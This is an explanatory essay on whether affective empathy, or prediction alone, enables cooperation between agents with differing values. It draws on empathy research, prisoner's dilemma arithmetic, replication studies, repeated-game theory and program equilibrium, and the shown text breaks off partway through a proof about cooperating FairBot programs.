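# Whether affective empathy enables cooperation between agents with differing values

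## What affective empathy, cooperation and differing values mean

Affective empathy is the capacity to feel something of what another feels because the other feels it. Psychologists usually contrast it with cognitive empathy, which is working out what another thinks, feels or wants without having to feel any of it. Since David Hume and Adam Smith in the eighteenth century, philosophers have looked for the roots of social and moral life in shared feeling. Economists, neuroscientists and some artificial intelligence researchers have studied the narrower question of whether shared feeling helps agents cooperate when they want different things, or whether an agent that only predicts others well would cooperate just as well. The question is difficult partly because "empathy", "cooperation" and "different values" each cover several things that can occur separately.

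### Five states in one scene

Suppose that Nadia, an engineer, has spent two years on a project and learns at a morning meeting that her department has cancelled it.

*Emotional contagion* is catching a feeling from others without noticing that it came from them. A colleague who arrives late to a glum room, without knowing what happened, may feel glum within a minute and blame a bad night's sleep. A common example, given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy*, is a newborn who cries on hearing another newborn cry. The psychologist Daniel Batson doubts this example. In *These Things Called Empathy* (2011), he points out that the babies in the best-known study were about an hour from their next feed, and that crying when a neighbour cries may be a bid for food.

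The engineer at the next desk sees Nadia's face fall and feels his own stomach drop, though he knows that the disappointment is hers. That is *affective empathy*. In his case it comes with only a hazy idea of what she thinks about the decision or what she will want next. He has no wish to help her, and before lunch he asks whether he could have her budget.

The head of the department feels nothing, but she foresaw how Nadia would take the news and which arguments Nadia would make, and she picked a morning when Nadia's allies were away. Her skill is *cognitive empathy*, often called perspective-taking or theory of mind. *Empathic Concern and Altruism in Humans* (Batson, 2009) describes good chess players and negotiators who also use it to anticipate and thwart an opponent.

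*Empathic concern* is a motive to improve another's situation for the other's sake. Affective empathy often leads to it, but it can also arise without affective empathy. A friend in the finance office had seen the decision the evening before, while Nadia was still cheerfully planning the next phase. He felt sorry for her and stayed late looking for another team that could house the project, although she had no distress for him to share. Batson makes the same point with a bystander's concern for an unconscious accident victim. He reserves the term for the emotion (sympathy, compassion, tenderness) and treats the motive as its product. Using the term for the motive is more useful here because the motive is what bears on cooperation.

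The intern cannot bear to see anyone cry. He is alarmed and upset on his own account, and he leaves to get coffee. This reaction is called *personal distress*. It can lead people to help, but according to Batson their goal is to end their own discomfort, so they may well leave if that is easier.

De Vignemont and Singer (2006), in *The empathic brain*, give a stricter definition. Under it, a person empathizes only if four conditions hold: the person is in an affective state; the state matches the other's; observing or imagining the other's state caused it; and the person knows that the other is its source. The head of the department fails the first condition. The friend in finance fails the second because he was sorry while Nadia was cheerful. The intern also fails the second, having been alarmed while Nadia was disappointed. The latecomer fails the fourth. Only the engineer at the next desk,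 who is trying to get Nadia's budget, meets all four.

It is unsettled how closely the two feelings must match. De Vignemont and Singer leave open whether it is enough for both to be unpleasant, or whether they must also match in intensity and detail. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the psychologist Martin Hoffman counts as empathy any feeling that suits the other's situation better than one's own, including sadness at the sight of a child who is playing happily and does not know that she is seriously ill. On his definition, the friend in finance was empathizing with Nadia after all. That definition seems too broad here, because to learn whether feeling *with* people or feeling *for* them supports cooperation, we need to be able to find one without the other.

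In practice, these states can occur together. Someone at the funeral of a friend's child may, within a few minutes, catch the mood of the room, imagine the parents' grief, feel sorry for them and be upset at having to be there. One state can also turn into another. Singer (2025), in *A neuroscience perspective on the plasticity of the social and relational brain*, describes how affective empathy becomes personal distress when it grows so intense that the line between self and other blurs and the observer feels the sufferer's burden as their own. People in personal distress often want to withdraw.

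Perspective-taking itself takes two forms, and the difference matters a good deal when values differ. I can ask how I would feel if someone cancelled my project, or I can ask how Nadia feels, given what I know of her. Psychologists call these the imagine-self and imagine-other perspectives. When two people want the same things, both questions will mostly give the same answer. If I have been hoping for months that someone would cancel my own project, I can tell that Nadia is relieved by imagining myself in her place. Batson says the imagine-self perspective can be a stepping stone to understanding someone, especially when information is limited, but he calls it a slippery one because people get caught up in their own reactions and lose sight of the other person.

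### What a study means by "empathy"

The psychologist Edward Titchener introduced the word "empathy" into English in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung*, "feeling into". Theodor Lipps had extended the German term from the theory of art to the question of how we know other minds. Until then, English writers had said "sympathy", which Hume and Smith used to mean sharing another's feelings. Many psychologists now use "sympathy" for empathic concern instead. Batson counted eight distinct states that some people call empathy. He found no historical or logical reason to prefer one set of labels, and asked only that authors state which labels they are using and use them consistently.

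Specialists use "empathy" to mean different things. When Batson wrote in a 2009 essay that empathy leads to altruism, he meant empathic concern. The primatologist Frans de Waal, commenting on the essay, meant something closer to shared feeling, and Batson began his reply by saying that they were probably not referring to the same phenomenon. The terminology is still unsettled. *Analysis of the Emotional Dynamics* (2026), on teenagers who witness bullying in physical education classes, follows the psychologist Cecilia Heyes in describing affective empathy as an automatic response that others often call emotional contagion.

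So a study's label is a weak guide to its subject, and a reader has to look at what the researchers induced or measured. *The influence of role awareness, empathy induction and trait empathy* (Herne, Hietanen and colleagues, 2022) defines affective empathy, cognitive empathy and empathic concern separately. But its "empathy induction" had people write down how a stranger would feel about receiving various sums of money. This was an exercise in cognitive empathy, because the task called for a judgement about the stranger's feelings. Some participants may also have begun to feel something as they wrote, and an earlier study with a similar task gave the researchers reason to expect this.

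Questionnaires raise the same problem. The Interpersonal Reactivity Index, one of the most widely used, has four scales: perspective-taking, identification with fictional characters, personal distress and empathic concern. None of them directly measures whether someone comes to feel what a real person in front of them feels, so a score on the index is at best indirect evidence of that. Yet *In Others' Shoes* (Artinger, Exadaktylos and colleagues, 2014), which defines empathy as the capacity to share the emotions of others, used the index as one of its measures of empathy. A newer instrument, the Questionnaire of Cognitive and Affective Empathy, does have an affective scale, but one of that scale's three parts is emotional contagion.

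Judith Hall, Fred Duong and Rachel Schwartz, writing for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, report that they asked more than 500 students and members of the public what empathy is and found no consensus. Nobody volunteered "feeling upset and not very capable in stressful situations", though researchers commonly score it as empathy on questionnaires. Hall and her colleagues advise dropping the word wherever possible and naming the particular feeling or skill.

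### The prisoner's dilemma

"Cooperation" has a more settled meaning, largely because of the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation, and in early 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. The mathematician Albert Tucker later added a story to explain it to psychologists. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), a prosecutor holds two bank robbers in separate cells and offers them the same terms. If only one confesses, he or she goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences for possessing firearms.

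Staying silent is the cooperative move, and confessing is called defecting. If we replace prison terms with points, so that more is better, the usual numbers are those in New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's dilemma*. Tanya's points come first in each cell.

| | Cinque cooperates | Cinque defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Tanya cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Tanya defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Cinque cooperates, Tanya gets 3 points by cooperating and 5 by defecting. If he defects, she gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. She does better by defecting whatever he does. Cinque faces the same payoffs, so both defect and get 1 point each, when they could have had 3 each by cooperating. If they meet only once, knowing Cinque's choice in advance would not help Tanya, because her best reply is the same either way.

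Any four payoffs produce the same dilemma if the temptation payoff for defecting alone (here 5) is higher than the reward for mutual cooperation (3), which is higher than the punishment for mutual defection (1), which is higher than the sucker's payoff for cooperating alone (0). Many authors add that the reward should be at least the average of the highest and lowest payoffs. Here the reward of 3 exceeds that average of 2.5, so players who meet repeatedly gain more by always cooperating than by taking turns exploiting each other.

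*Cooperation* is acting so that each side does better, by its own values, than if both had pursued only their own ends. Only the top left cell meets this definition. If Tanya stays silent while Cinque confesses, she has made the cooperative move but gets 0 points, so no cooperation has taken place.

The phrase "by its own values" also separates cooperation from kindness. Empathic concern responds to how well off the other person seems to be, and Batson notes that this impression may be wrong and that the other person may not share it. If the friend in finance moves Nadia's project to a team she despises, he has not cooperated with her, even though he acted out of concern.

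The points in the table need not represent selfish goals. They record how well each outcome serves whatever the player wants, so two devoted charity directors can face the same dilemma as two bank robbers. The robbers' story does assume that both care much more about their own freedom than about each other. Caring can be modelled by relaxing this assumption and giving each agent a concern weight, λ, which is the share of its objective that goes to the other's payoff. Adding one person's payoff to another's in this way assumes a common scale, whereas the original dilemma holds without any comparison of Tanya's 3 with Cinque's 3.

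### Three ways to want different things

Two sisters who both want the last slice of cake have *conflicting interests*. They value the same kind of thing, each for herself, so a second slice would end the conflict.

Bill owns a blue cap but prefers red, and Rose owns a red cap but prefers blue. This example comes from the same encyclopedia entry as the bank robbers. Bill and Rose have *differing priorities*: they rank several goods differently, so each can give up what they value less for what they value more. Both can gain by swapping, without any extra caps, but each is still tempted to cheat. Suppose each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3. Swapping gives each of them 3, and not swapping gives each 1. If only one hands over a cap, that person is left with 0 and the other has both caps, worth 4. This is another prisoner's dilemma, with a slightly smaller temptation to cheat.

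Two people have *opposed ends* when one finds worthless or bad what the other ultimately wants. For example, one neighbour may love the local fox hunt and want it to survive, while another thinks it cruel. A second hunt would make matters worse for the neighbour who opposes hunting, and no trade would make them agree about foxes. They may still have something to cooperate on. Suppose the village is about to vote on the hunt, and each neighbour can spend savings on leaflets that would cancel out the other's. Each would most like to be the only one spending, but would rather neither spent than both did. These preferences form another prisoner's dilemma, and both neighbours could gain by keeping their money, without changing their views on hunting.

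Shared feeling plausibly works differently in each of these cases. The engineer who wants Nadia's budget knows what she has lost, because he wants it too. But if her project was software for monitoring staff, and he thinks such software is wrong, he can still feel her disappointment and may sincerely wish she were happier. Neither the feeling nor the wish gives him any reason to want the project back.

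Most experiments on empathy and cooperation test only conflicting interests, because researchers pay participants in money and everyone wants more of it. Herne and colleagues used the dictator game, in which one person divided 16 euros with a stranger who had no say. Artinger and colleagues used that game and the ultimatum game, in which the second person can refuse the offer and leave both with nothing. In both games, the two people want the same money. The dictator game is even less relevant here, because the recipient makes no decision and the game measures generosity rather than cooperation. Results from such games may carry over to people with differing priorities or opposed ends, but showing that they do requires a separate argument.

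The subject comes down to three questions, and a yes to one does not settle the others. The first is whether affective empathy supports cooperation at all. To do so, the feeling would have to produce a motive, and the motive would have to lead to an act that leaves both sides better off. The example of the engineer at the next desk shows how easily this process can stop at the feeling.

*Prediction* is forecasting what another agent will do, whether or not the forecaster cares about that agent's outcomes. It may draw on cognitive empathy, but it doesn't require any understanding of the other agent's mind. For example, a shopkeeper can tell from till records that a customer will come in for milk at eight. If a good forecaster would cooperate out of self-interest alone, then finding that empathic people cooperate does not show that their affective empathy caused them to cooperate.

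Does understanding another's values require adopting them? *Adopting a value* means making another's end one's own, so that one would pursue it even if the other ceased to exist. If Nadia died tomorrow, a friend who had acted only for her sake would have no further reason to keep the project alive, while a colleague who had adopted her end would carry on. The economists John Harsanyi and Ken Binmore have tried to describe understanding without adoption through "empathetic preferences", which rank being one person in one situation against being another person in another. If such understanding is impossible, the neighbour who opposes the hunt could understand the man who loves it only by coming to want it herself.

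## How caring about another changes the choice

For affective empathy to lead to cooperation, an agent has to notice the other's state and feel something of it. The feeling then has to turn into concern, and the concern has to be strong enough to change which option she prefers. The process can stop at any of these steps, and researchers who induce "empathy" in a laboratory mostly test only the last one.

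According to Batson, empathic concern arises when someone perceives another as in need and also values that person's welfare for its own sake. A rival who sees how badly Nadia is taking the news but doesn't care about her welfare will feel no concern. Neither will a devoted friend who thinks she is fine because she hides her disappointment.

Shared feeling can backfire by turning into distress instead of concern, as it did for the intern who went out for coffee. The psychologist Eric Stocks, commenting on Batson's essay, wrote that people who imagine themselves in a victim's place typically feel something like the victim's emotion, such as sadness, embarrassment or anger. A player in a prisoner's dilemma who comes to share an unpleasant feeling this way can escape it by no longer thinking about the other player and defecting.

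People's concern for others does not depend on similarity to themselves. Batson and his colleagues gave undergraduate women a newspaper article about a volunteer who was helping Kayla with exercises after a severe leg fracture. In one version Kayla was a 20-year-old student at their own university, and in the others she was a three-year-old child, an adult dog or a puppy. The women rated the student as most similar to themselves but felt the least concern for her (4.25 on a seven-point scale, against 5.42 for the child, 5.22 for the dog and 4.84 for the puppy). Batson thinks that concern for strangers grew out of parental care. The result is only mildly encouraging for cooperation between unlike agents, because no reader had reason to object to Kayla's recovery.

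Batson's *empathy-altruism hypothesis* holds that empathic concern produces a motive whose ultimate goal is to increase the other's welfare. In-Mind's *Altruism* defines the motive more narrowly, as a motive to relieve the particular need that aroused the concern. The psychologist Robert Cialdini's rival negative-state relief hypothesis holds that seeing someone suffer makes people sad and that they help to cheer themselves up. Batson cites research by Mark Sibicky and colleagues that provides evidence against such accounts. When help would bring short-term relief but might do long-term harm, participants led to feel concern helped less. People who only wanted to feel good about having helped would have had no reason to help less.

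The dispute matters less when the agent faces a single choice with no way out, since either motive pushes her towards helping. The motives lead to different choices when she has an easier way to cheer herself up. Batson wrote that he knew of no evidence that the other states called empathy produce altruistic motivation, except by promoting empathic concern. If he is right, affective empathy contributes to cooperation only to the extent that it leads to concern.

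### How much concern is enough

Suppose Tanya, the bank robber, has come to care about Cinque with a concern weight of λ. She now tries to maximise (1 − λ) times her own points plus λ times his. The weight applies to his points rather than his overall satisfaction, because his satisfaction might include his concern for her points, which would make the calculation circular.

If Cinque cooperates and Tanya does too, each gets 3 points, which she values at 3(1 − λ) + 3λ = 3. If she defects instead, she gets 5 and he gets 0, which she values at 5(1 − λ). Cooperating therefore beats defecting by

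3 − 5(1 − λ) = 5λ − 2.

If Cinque defects and Tanya cooperates, she gets 0 and he gets 5, which she values at 5λ. If she defects too, each gets 1, which she values at 1. Cooperating now beats defecting by

5λ − 1.

The first expression is positive when λ is above 0.4, and the second when λ is above 0.2.

| Concern weight λ | Advantage of cooperating if Cinque cooperates | Advantage of cooperating if Cinque defects | Tanya's best choice |
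|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | −1 | Defect |
| 0.1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | Defect |
| 0.3 | −0.5 | +0.5 | The opposite of Cinque's move |
| 0.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 | Cooperate |

If Tanya gives Cinque's points a weight below 0.2, she defects whatever he does. Her concern for him may still be genuine. With a weight of 0.15, she would give up one of her own points to bring him six, but no choice in this game lets her make such a good trade. An observer who saw only her choice could not tell her apart from someone who didn't care about him at all.

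When λ is between 0.2 and 0.4, her best reply is the opposite of Cinque's move. If he defects, she loses 1 point by cooperating and he gains 4. If he cooperates, she loses 2 points by cooperating and he gains only 3. So she needs less concern for him to cooperate when he defects than when he cooperates. This seems perverse because the calculation holds λ fixed whatever Cinque does, whereas most of us feel warmer towards people who have treated us well.

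Two players with weights in this middle range can easily fail to coordinate, since each wants to cooperate only if the other will not. Suppose both have a weight of 0.3 and neither can see the other's move. The only equilibrium in which both follow the same strategy is for each to cooperate half the time. They then average 2.25 points each, which is more than the 1 point that players who don't care about each other get, but less than the 3 points they would get if both cooperated. Knowing Cinque's choice in advance made no difference to a selfish Tanya, but with a weight of 0.3, her best choice depends on it.

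If Tanya's weight on Cinque's points is above 0.4, cooperating is her best choice whatever he does. She doesn't need him to promise anything, and she doesn't need to predict his move or expect to meet him again. She also doesn't have to value his points as much as her own, since at 0.4 she still counts hers one and a half times as heavily. If both players have weights above 0.4, both cooperate and each gets 3 points.

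These thresholds depend on the payoffs. If T is the temptation payoff, R the reward, P the punishment and S the sucker's payoff, cooperating with a cooperator requires a weight above (T − R)/(T − S), which here is (5 − 3)/(5 − 0) = 0.4. Cooperating with a defector requires a weight above (P − S)/(T − S), which here is (1 − 0)/(5 − 0) = 0.2.

Cooperation also requires less concern for the other when the players have different priorities, because each can do the other a large favour while giving up little. When Bill hands Rose his blue cap, he loses something worth 1 to him and she gains something worth 3 to her, whether or not she hands over her own. He therefore needs a weight above 1/(1 + 3), or 0.25. If each valued the other's cap at 10, a weight of about 0.09 would be enough. But when two people want the same money, a euro given away costs the giver exactly what the receiver gains, so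 a simple gift requires a weight above 0.5.

### Experiments that induced empathy

Researchers can set a weight like λ directly in simulated agents, but with people they have to arouse concern and measure its effect. In *Empathy-induced altruism in a prisoner's dilemma*, Batson and Moran (1999) wrote that psychologists had run more than 2,000 studies of the dilemma by the early 1990s, and that none had tested whether inducing empathy for the other player would increase cooperation. They tested this with 60 undergraduate women in a one-trial dilemma.

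Researchers usually induce empathy with a story and an instruction. Participants learn about something bad that has happened to another person. The researchers ask one group to imagine how that person feels about it and how it has affected their life, and ask another group to stay objective and detached. Participants then rate how sympathetic, compassionate or tender they feel, which lets the researchers check whether the instructions worked. These ratings measure empathic concern, not whether participants came to share the other person's feeling.

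Batson and Moran found significantly more cooperation among the women they had led to feel empathy. They also described the game to some participants as a social exchange and to others as a business transaction. The business description reduced cooperation only among women without induced empathy. Batson and Moran took this as support for treating altruism as distinct from moral motivation.

A woman who cooperates in that game might expect her partner to cooperate and want to be fair. Batson and Ahmad (2001), in *Empathy-induced altruism in a prisoner's dilemma II*, ruled out this explanation by telling 60 women that the other person had already defected. Each woman therefore knew that defecting was in her self-interest, and with only one trial, her partner could not repay her later for cooperating. Among women without induced empathy, 5% still cooperated, compared with 45% of those with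 it.

This result fits the arithmetic. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a woman who declines to punish a defector behaves as if she gave the other player's payoff a weight above 0.2. But more than half of the women with induced empathy still defected. The others were generous, but they did not achieve cooperation as defined here, because each did worse than if she had defected too.

Both experiments were small, and the other player was fictitious in both. *Experimentally Induced Empathy does not Affect Monetarily Incentivized Dictator Game Behavior* (Lönnqvist and Walkowitz, 2018) reports that Batson and Moran had ten women in each of six conditions, who played for lottery tickets worth about 50 cents on average. Also, someone who has just been told to imagine a stranger's unhappiness can guess what a nice person would do next, and may do it for that reason.

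It is also unclear how much telling people to imagine another's feelings adds to the concern they already feel. McAuliffe, Carter and Berhane (2020), in *Is Empathy the Default Response to Suffering?*, collected 177 effect sizes from 85 papers that used such instructions. Compared with no instructions, telling people to remain objective lowered their empathic concern, but telling them to imagine the other's feelings did not significantly raise it. The result held under most corrections for publication bias. So when an experiment compares people told to imagine the other's feelings with people told to remain objective, much of the difference may come from the second group suppressing concern they would otherwise have felt. That would still be evidence that concern affects cooperation, but much weaker evidence that a programme to promote empathy could increase cooperation above its usual level.

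### Failures to repeat the result

In 2018 Lönnqvist and Walkowitz wrote that nobody had replicated Batson and Moran's experiment, although other authors had cited it around 300 times. The closest thing to a replication is a pair of experiments that Xu and colleagues ran in 2012. *Empathy and cooperation vary with gender in Chinese junior high school adolescents* (Wu, Bu and colleagues, 2023) reports that empathy increased cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma and made people more forgiving after a partner's defection in the first experiment, but had no significant effect on cooperation in the second.

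The most sustained challenge is Lv's doctoral thesis at Queen Mary University of London, *The Effects of Empathy on Cooperation*. Lv ran four studies with about 540 participants using the public goods game, in which group members decide how much of their own money to put into a common pot that grows and is then shared equally. The group earns the most if everyone contributes everything, but each member earns the most by contributing nothing. Lv first tried and failed to reproduce a highly cited positive finding in this game. The later studies also found little effect, and Lv concluded that inducing empathy is not an effective way to promote cooperation in public goods games with real money. Wu and colleagues report that Lv also conducted a meta-analysis of 11 earlier studies and found a mixed and unstable relationship between empathy and cooperation.

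*Can Empathy Promote Cooperation when Status and Money Matter?* (Osman, Lv and Proulx, 2018) describes four experiments with 421 participants in more detail. The designs closely match those in Lv's thesis, so some of the experiments are probably the same, and the two works should not be counted as eight separate failures. In the first three experiments, each participant played ten rounds with three fictitious players. In the empathy condition, these players' profiles described a break-up, a car accident and a stolen phone, and participants followed an instruction modelled on Batson and Moran's. In the control condition, the profiles described swimming, cycling and running.

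Induced empathy did not raise contributions in every case. When all players had equal funds, people contributed 44% of their tokens with induced empathy and 47% without it. When participants earned a high or low allowance through a test, those with the low allowance contributed 60% with induced empathy and 47% without it, while those with the high allowance contributed 31% with it and 38% without it. Averaged over both allowances, there was almost no effect. In the last experiment, 160 people played in real pairs, and induced empathy raised average contributions from 54% to about 62%. Osman and colleagues classed this effect as small too, but this was the experiment with a single, real partner, and its participants also reported the strongest empathy.

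The inductions may be part of the problem. In the experiment with equal funds, participants asked to stay detached reported slightly more empathy than those asked to imagine the others' feelings. Of the participants in the first three experiments who gave a clear answer, 40% did not believe that the other players were real. Osman and colleagues found that believers and disbelievers contributed almost identically. This may mean that the deception did no harm, or that participants were responding to the rules and the running totals and gave little weight to anyone's feelings.

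Wu and colleagues tested 157 Chinese eighth-graders in real groups of four. Some pupils read about a first-year student who needed help after a personal upheaval, and the others read about China's climate. The first text raised its readers' average empathy rating from 2.79 to 5.16 on a seven-point scale. In the first round of a public goods game, boys who had read it contributed 61 of their 100 game yuan, against 40 for boys who had read about the climate. Girls contributed 57 and 55 respectively. Over all six rounds the difference disappeared, and the pupils who had read about the climate contributed slightly more. Wu and colleagues conclude that empathy facilitates cooperation, but on this evidence the effect was brief and confined to boys. They suggest that feedback from the first round, and new partners in every round, may have outweighed the effect.

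Another problem is that the pupils felt for a student in a story, while their contributions went to classmates. A concern weight applies to a particular person, so a high weight on the student's welfare gives no reason to favour three other people. Even concern for someone in the group may not be enough to make a pupil contribute. In this game, once the pot passed 200 yuan, each extra yuan cost its contributor half a yuan and brought each of the other three half a yuan. A pupil who gave the other three's combined winnings a weight of λ would contribute when λ exceeded 0.25, but one who cared about only one of them would need a weight above 0.5.

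The same point may explain an exception among the dictator-game studies that Herne and colleagues review. Klimecki and colleagues found that people gave more after watching videos of suffering. The participants may have thought their money would go to the people suffering in the videos. Other researchers also used distressing images or videos but had participants give to anonymous strangers, and they found no overall effect.

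The larger null results come from dictator games. Lönnqvist and Walkowitz asked 476 dictators to split 10 euros either 8 to 2 or 5 to 5. Beforehand, half wrote three sentences about the recipient's feelings and half wrote about yesterday's weather. The first group reported more empathy. They also chose the equal split more often (37% against 31%), but chance could easily produce that difference. With a sample this large, the study had more than a 99% chance of detecting an effect of the size typical in social psychology. In Herne and colleagues' experiment, people given the empathy writing task gave an average of 7.21 euros out of 16, while the others gave 6.19, a difference just short of statistical significance. Most of that gap came from people who did not yet know whether they would be dictator or recipient. Among those who knew they were dictators, the averages were 5.59 and 5.36 euros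 respectively.

Lönnqvist and Walkowitz regard their design as a more straightforward test of empathy than the prisoner's dilemma, but in one respect it is a harder test. Moving from 8–2 to 5–5 costs the dictator 3 euros and brings the recipient 3, so concern alone would justify the equal split only if the dictator gave the recipient's payoff a weight above 0.5. An exercise that raised this weight from 0.1 to 0.45 would turn a defector into a cooperator in the prisoner's dilemma but would not change a selfish dictator's choice. The recipients also gave dictators little reason for concern, which on Batson's account requires a perceived need, because they were in no particular trouble and were about to receive 2 euros.

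Batson had expected empathy to matter little in such games. In a 2009 discussion on the National Humanities Center's website, he said that most behavioural economics experiments probably evoke social norms and a desire to look good instead. On this view, the dictator-game results don't count against his hypothesis. But if concern for others rarely operates when people openly divide money with strangers, it may also have little effect in markets or negotiations.

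Repeated play with mistakes gives a more favourable result. *How to Overcome the Detrimental Effects of Noise in Social Interaction* (Van Lange, Ouwerkerk and Tazelaar) examines "noise", meaning accidental gaps between what a player intends and what the partner receives. It found that noise damages cooperation when the partner plays tit for tat, which means cooperating first and then copying the other's last move. If both sides play this way, one accidental defection makes them take turns exploiting each other. With our payoffs, they then average 2.5 points instead of 3. *The benefits of empathy* (Rumble, Van Lange and Parks, 2010) found that noise reduced cooperation in general but did no damage where empathy-motivated cooperation was present.

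This may be because, for a player with a weight above 0.4, a partner's defection does not change the best reply, so an accidental defection does not set off repeated retaliation. In Batson and Ahmad's single-round experiment, some women likewise declined to retaliate. Empathy may therefore do more to keep cooperation going after a misunderstanding than to start it among strangers. However, a player could show similar patience without feeling empathy, by following a rule of returning slightly more than she received.

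Together, these results make it unlikely that induced empathy has a large, general effect on cooperation, but they do not rule out a small one. The averages in the two dictator experiments and in the real pairs at Queen Mary all leaned in the predicted direction, as one would expect if there were a small effect. Any effect seems most likely when there is one partner clearly in need and the stakes are low. Anyone who wants to rely on the 45% figure should first repeat that experiment with several hundred people and a real partner.

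None of this evidence isolates affective empathy, because the inductions call on cognitive empathy and the checks measure concern. Questionnaires come a little closer to isolating it. In a statistical model that Herne and colleagues fitted to their data, dictators who knew their role gave the recipient about 15 cents more for each extra point on a 48-point affective empathy scale. But the simple correlation between the scale and giving was weak and not significant, and an automated search had selected the model. *A dual-edged sword* found that people who described themselves as empathetic did not cooperate more overall in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They became either highly cooperative or highly uncooperative, depending on the conditions they met.

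### What the players wanted

The players in all these games had conflicting interests over lottery tickets, tokens or cash. No experimenter gave two players goods that they ranked differently, although modest concern for the other player would probably achieve the most in that case, judging by the arithmetic. No player had reason to think that the other's winnings would pay for something bad.

One of Lv's studies comes closest to the question of values. It gave participants information about personal values, and shared social values predicted cooperation over and above empathy. People may like those who share their values, or expect them to cooperate, and the second explanation would involve prediction more than caring. Either way, the finding casts some doubt on the hope that empathy can make up for a lack of shared values, since people with differing values, who most need a substitute,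 have no such agreement to draw on.

Using cash prizes also hides the difference between caring about a partner's welfare and wanting her projects to succeed. Money makes the winner better off and helps her pursue whatever she wants, so both motives lead to the same choice. They could lead to different choices if the players had opposed ends. Suppose the fox-hunting neighbour's winnings went straight to the hunt. The neighbour who opposes hunting might read about his recent bereavement, feel for him sincerely and wish him well, but still not know whether letting him win would be kind. She would have to decide whether she cared about the man or about what he wanted, a decision the experiments never required anyone to make.

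## How prediction alone can produce cooperation

Self-interested players never face that decision. If Tanya gives Cinque's points no weight, she only has to work out what he will do. As we have seen, this doesn't help her in a single prisoner's dilemma. Prediction becomes useful when Cinque's choice depends on hers, because she can then expect him to cooperate if she does. Game theorists and computer scientists have found several ways to create that dependence between players who don't care about each other.

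### Meeting again

Suppose Tanya and Cinque play repeatedly, and each follows a *trigger strategy*, cooperating until the other defects and then defecting forever. Let δ (delta) be how much the next round counts compared with the present one. It can reflect impatience, the chance that there will be no next round, or both.

If Tanya keeps cooperating, she gets 3 points in every round, which are worth

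3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

If she defects now, she gets 5 points and then 1 point in every later round, which are worth

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5, so the next round must count at least half as much as the present one. Two perfectly patient players who tossed a coin after each round to decide whether to continue would just meet this condition. For other payoffs, the threshold is (T − R)/(T − P).

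The threat is believable because once the players expect each other to defect forever, each does best by defecting. A player who cared about the other might find it harder to carry out the threat. The threat supports cooperation only if the players don't know which round is last. If they do, both will defect in that round because no later round remains in which to punish them. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

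Under a trigger strategy, one mistake ends cooperation permanently, whereas tit for tat lets a defector make amends. If Tanya defects once against tit for tat, she gains 2 points, but to restore cooperation she must then cooperate while Cinque retaliates, and take 0 points instead of 3. This deters her only if the next round counts at least two-thirds as much as the present one, so the milder threat requires more patient players. *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness* (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) cites the work of Robert Axelrod, the political scientist who made tit for tat famous, as evidence that reciprocity can emerge even between enemies at war.

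The *folk theorem* covers far more than these two strategies. A player's *threat point* is the most she can get when the other player tries to keep her score as low as possible. In this game it is 1 point, because Cinque can always defect and the best reply to that is to defect too. According to the theorem, players who are patient enough can sustain any pattern of play that gives each of them more than their threat point on average.

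Under the theorem, repetition makes cooperation possible but not necessarily likely or fair. Suppose Cinque always cooperates, Tanya defects in every third round, and each threatens permanent defection if the other departs from this pattern. Tanya averages about 3.67 points per round and Cinque averages 2. She is exploiting him, but he accepts it because refusing would leave him with 1. Permanent mutual defection is also an equilibrium, and the players still have to settle on one pattern among infinitely many.

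This can work even when they want different things. If Bill and Rose each receive a new cap every week in the colour the other prefers, the formula gives a threshold of (4 − 3)/(4 − 1), or one third. If each valued the other's cap at 10, the threshold would be 0.1. Different priorities make cooperation easier here, just as they lowered the concern each needed for a single swap. If the village voted every year, the neighbours who disagree about fox hunting could use the same kind of threat to keep each other from spending money on leaflets.

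Prediction even has an advantage over caring here, because it doesn't require comparing one player's payoffs with the other's. Each player's threshold for δ depends only on that player's own payoffs, so multiplying all of Cinque's points by a thousand would change neither threshold. Concern weights need a common scale, and it is hard to say what that would be for a hunter and someone who thinks hunting is cruel.

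### Reading each other's programs

Players who meet only once have no later round in which to punish each other. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, showed that inspection can replace the threat. Each player submits a computer program that will choose for her, and each program can read the other's text before choosing. In his example, two programmers are deciding whether to open their private disk space to the public. Suppose both submit this program:

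*If the other program is identical to this one, cooperate. Otherwise, defect.*

The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player gets 3 points. If Tanya submits anything else, Cinque's program defects and she gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching programs alone, so Tennenholtz calls the pair a *program equilibrium*. He also proved a counterpart of the folk theorem for games played only once, showing that suitable programs can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least their threat point.

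The dilemma remains, because Tanya would still get 5 points if she could defect against a cooperating program. But a program that defects has a different text, and Cinque's program would detect the difference. She has a reason to cooperate because his program commits him to a response that depends on her program.

Requiring identical texts makes the arrangement fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding an irrelevant comment to one program would make the other defect. If each program instead simulated the other and copied its choice, each simulation would contain another, without end.

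Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) used proof instead of simulation in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*. Their program FairBot searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two FairBots cooperate rather than wait for each other forever, even if different people wrote them in different programming languages.

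1. Let A be the statement that Tanya's FairBot cooperates with Cinque's, and B the statement that Cinque's cooperates with Tanya's.
2. If there is a proof of A, Cinque's program will find it and cooperate, which makes B true. In the same way, a proof of B would make A true. Anyone can establish both facts by reading the code, so the formal system in which the programs search for proofs can establish them too.
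3. A proof of "A and B" would supply a proof of each part. The system can therefore prove that if "A and B" is provable, then "A and B" is true.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, applies to any formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic. If such a system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself.
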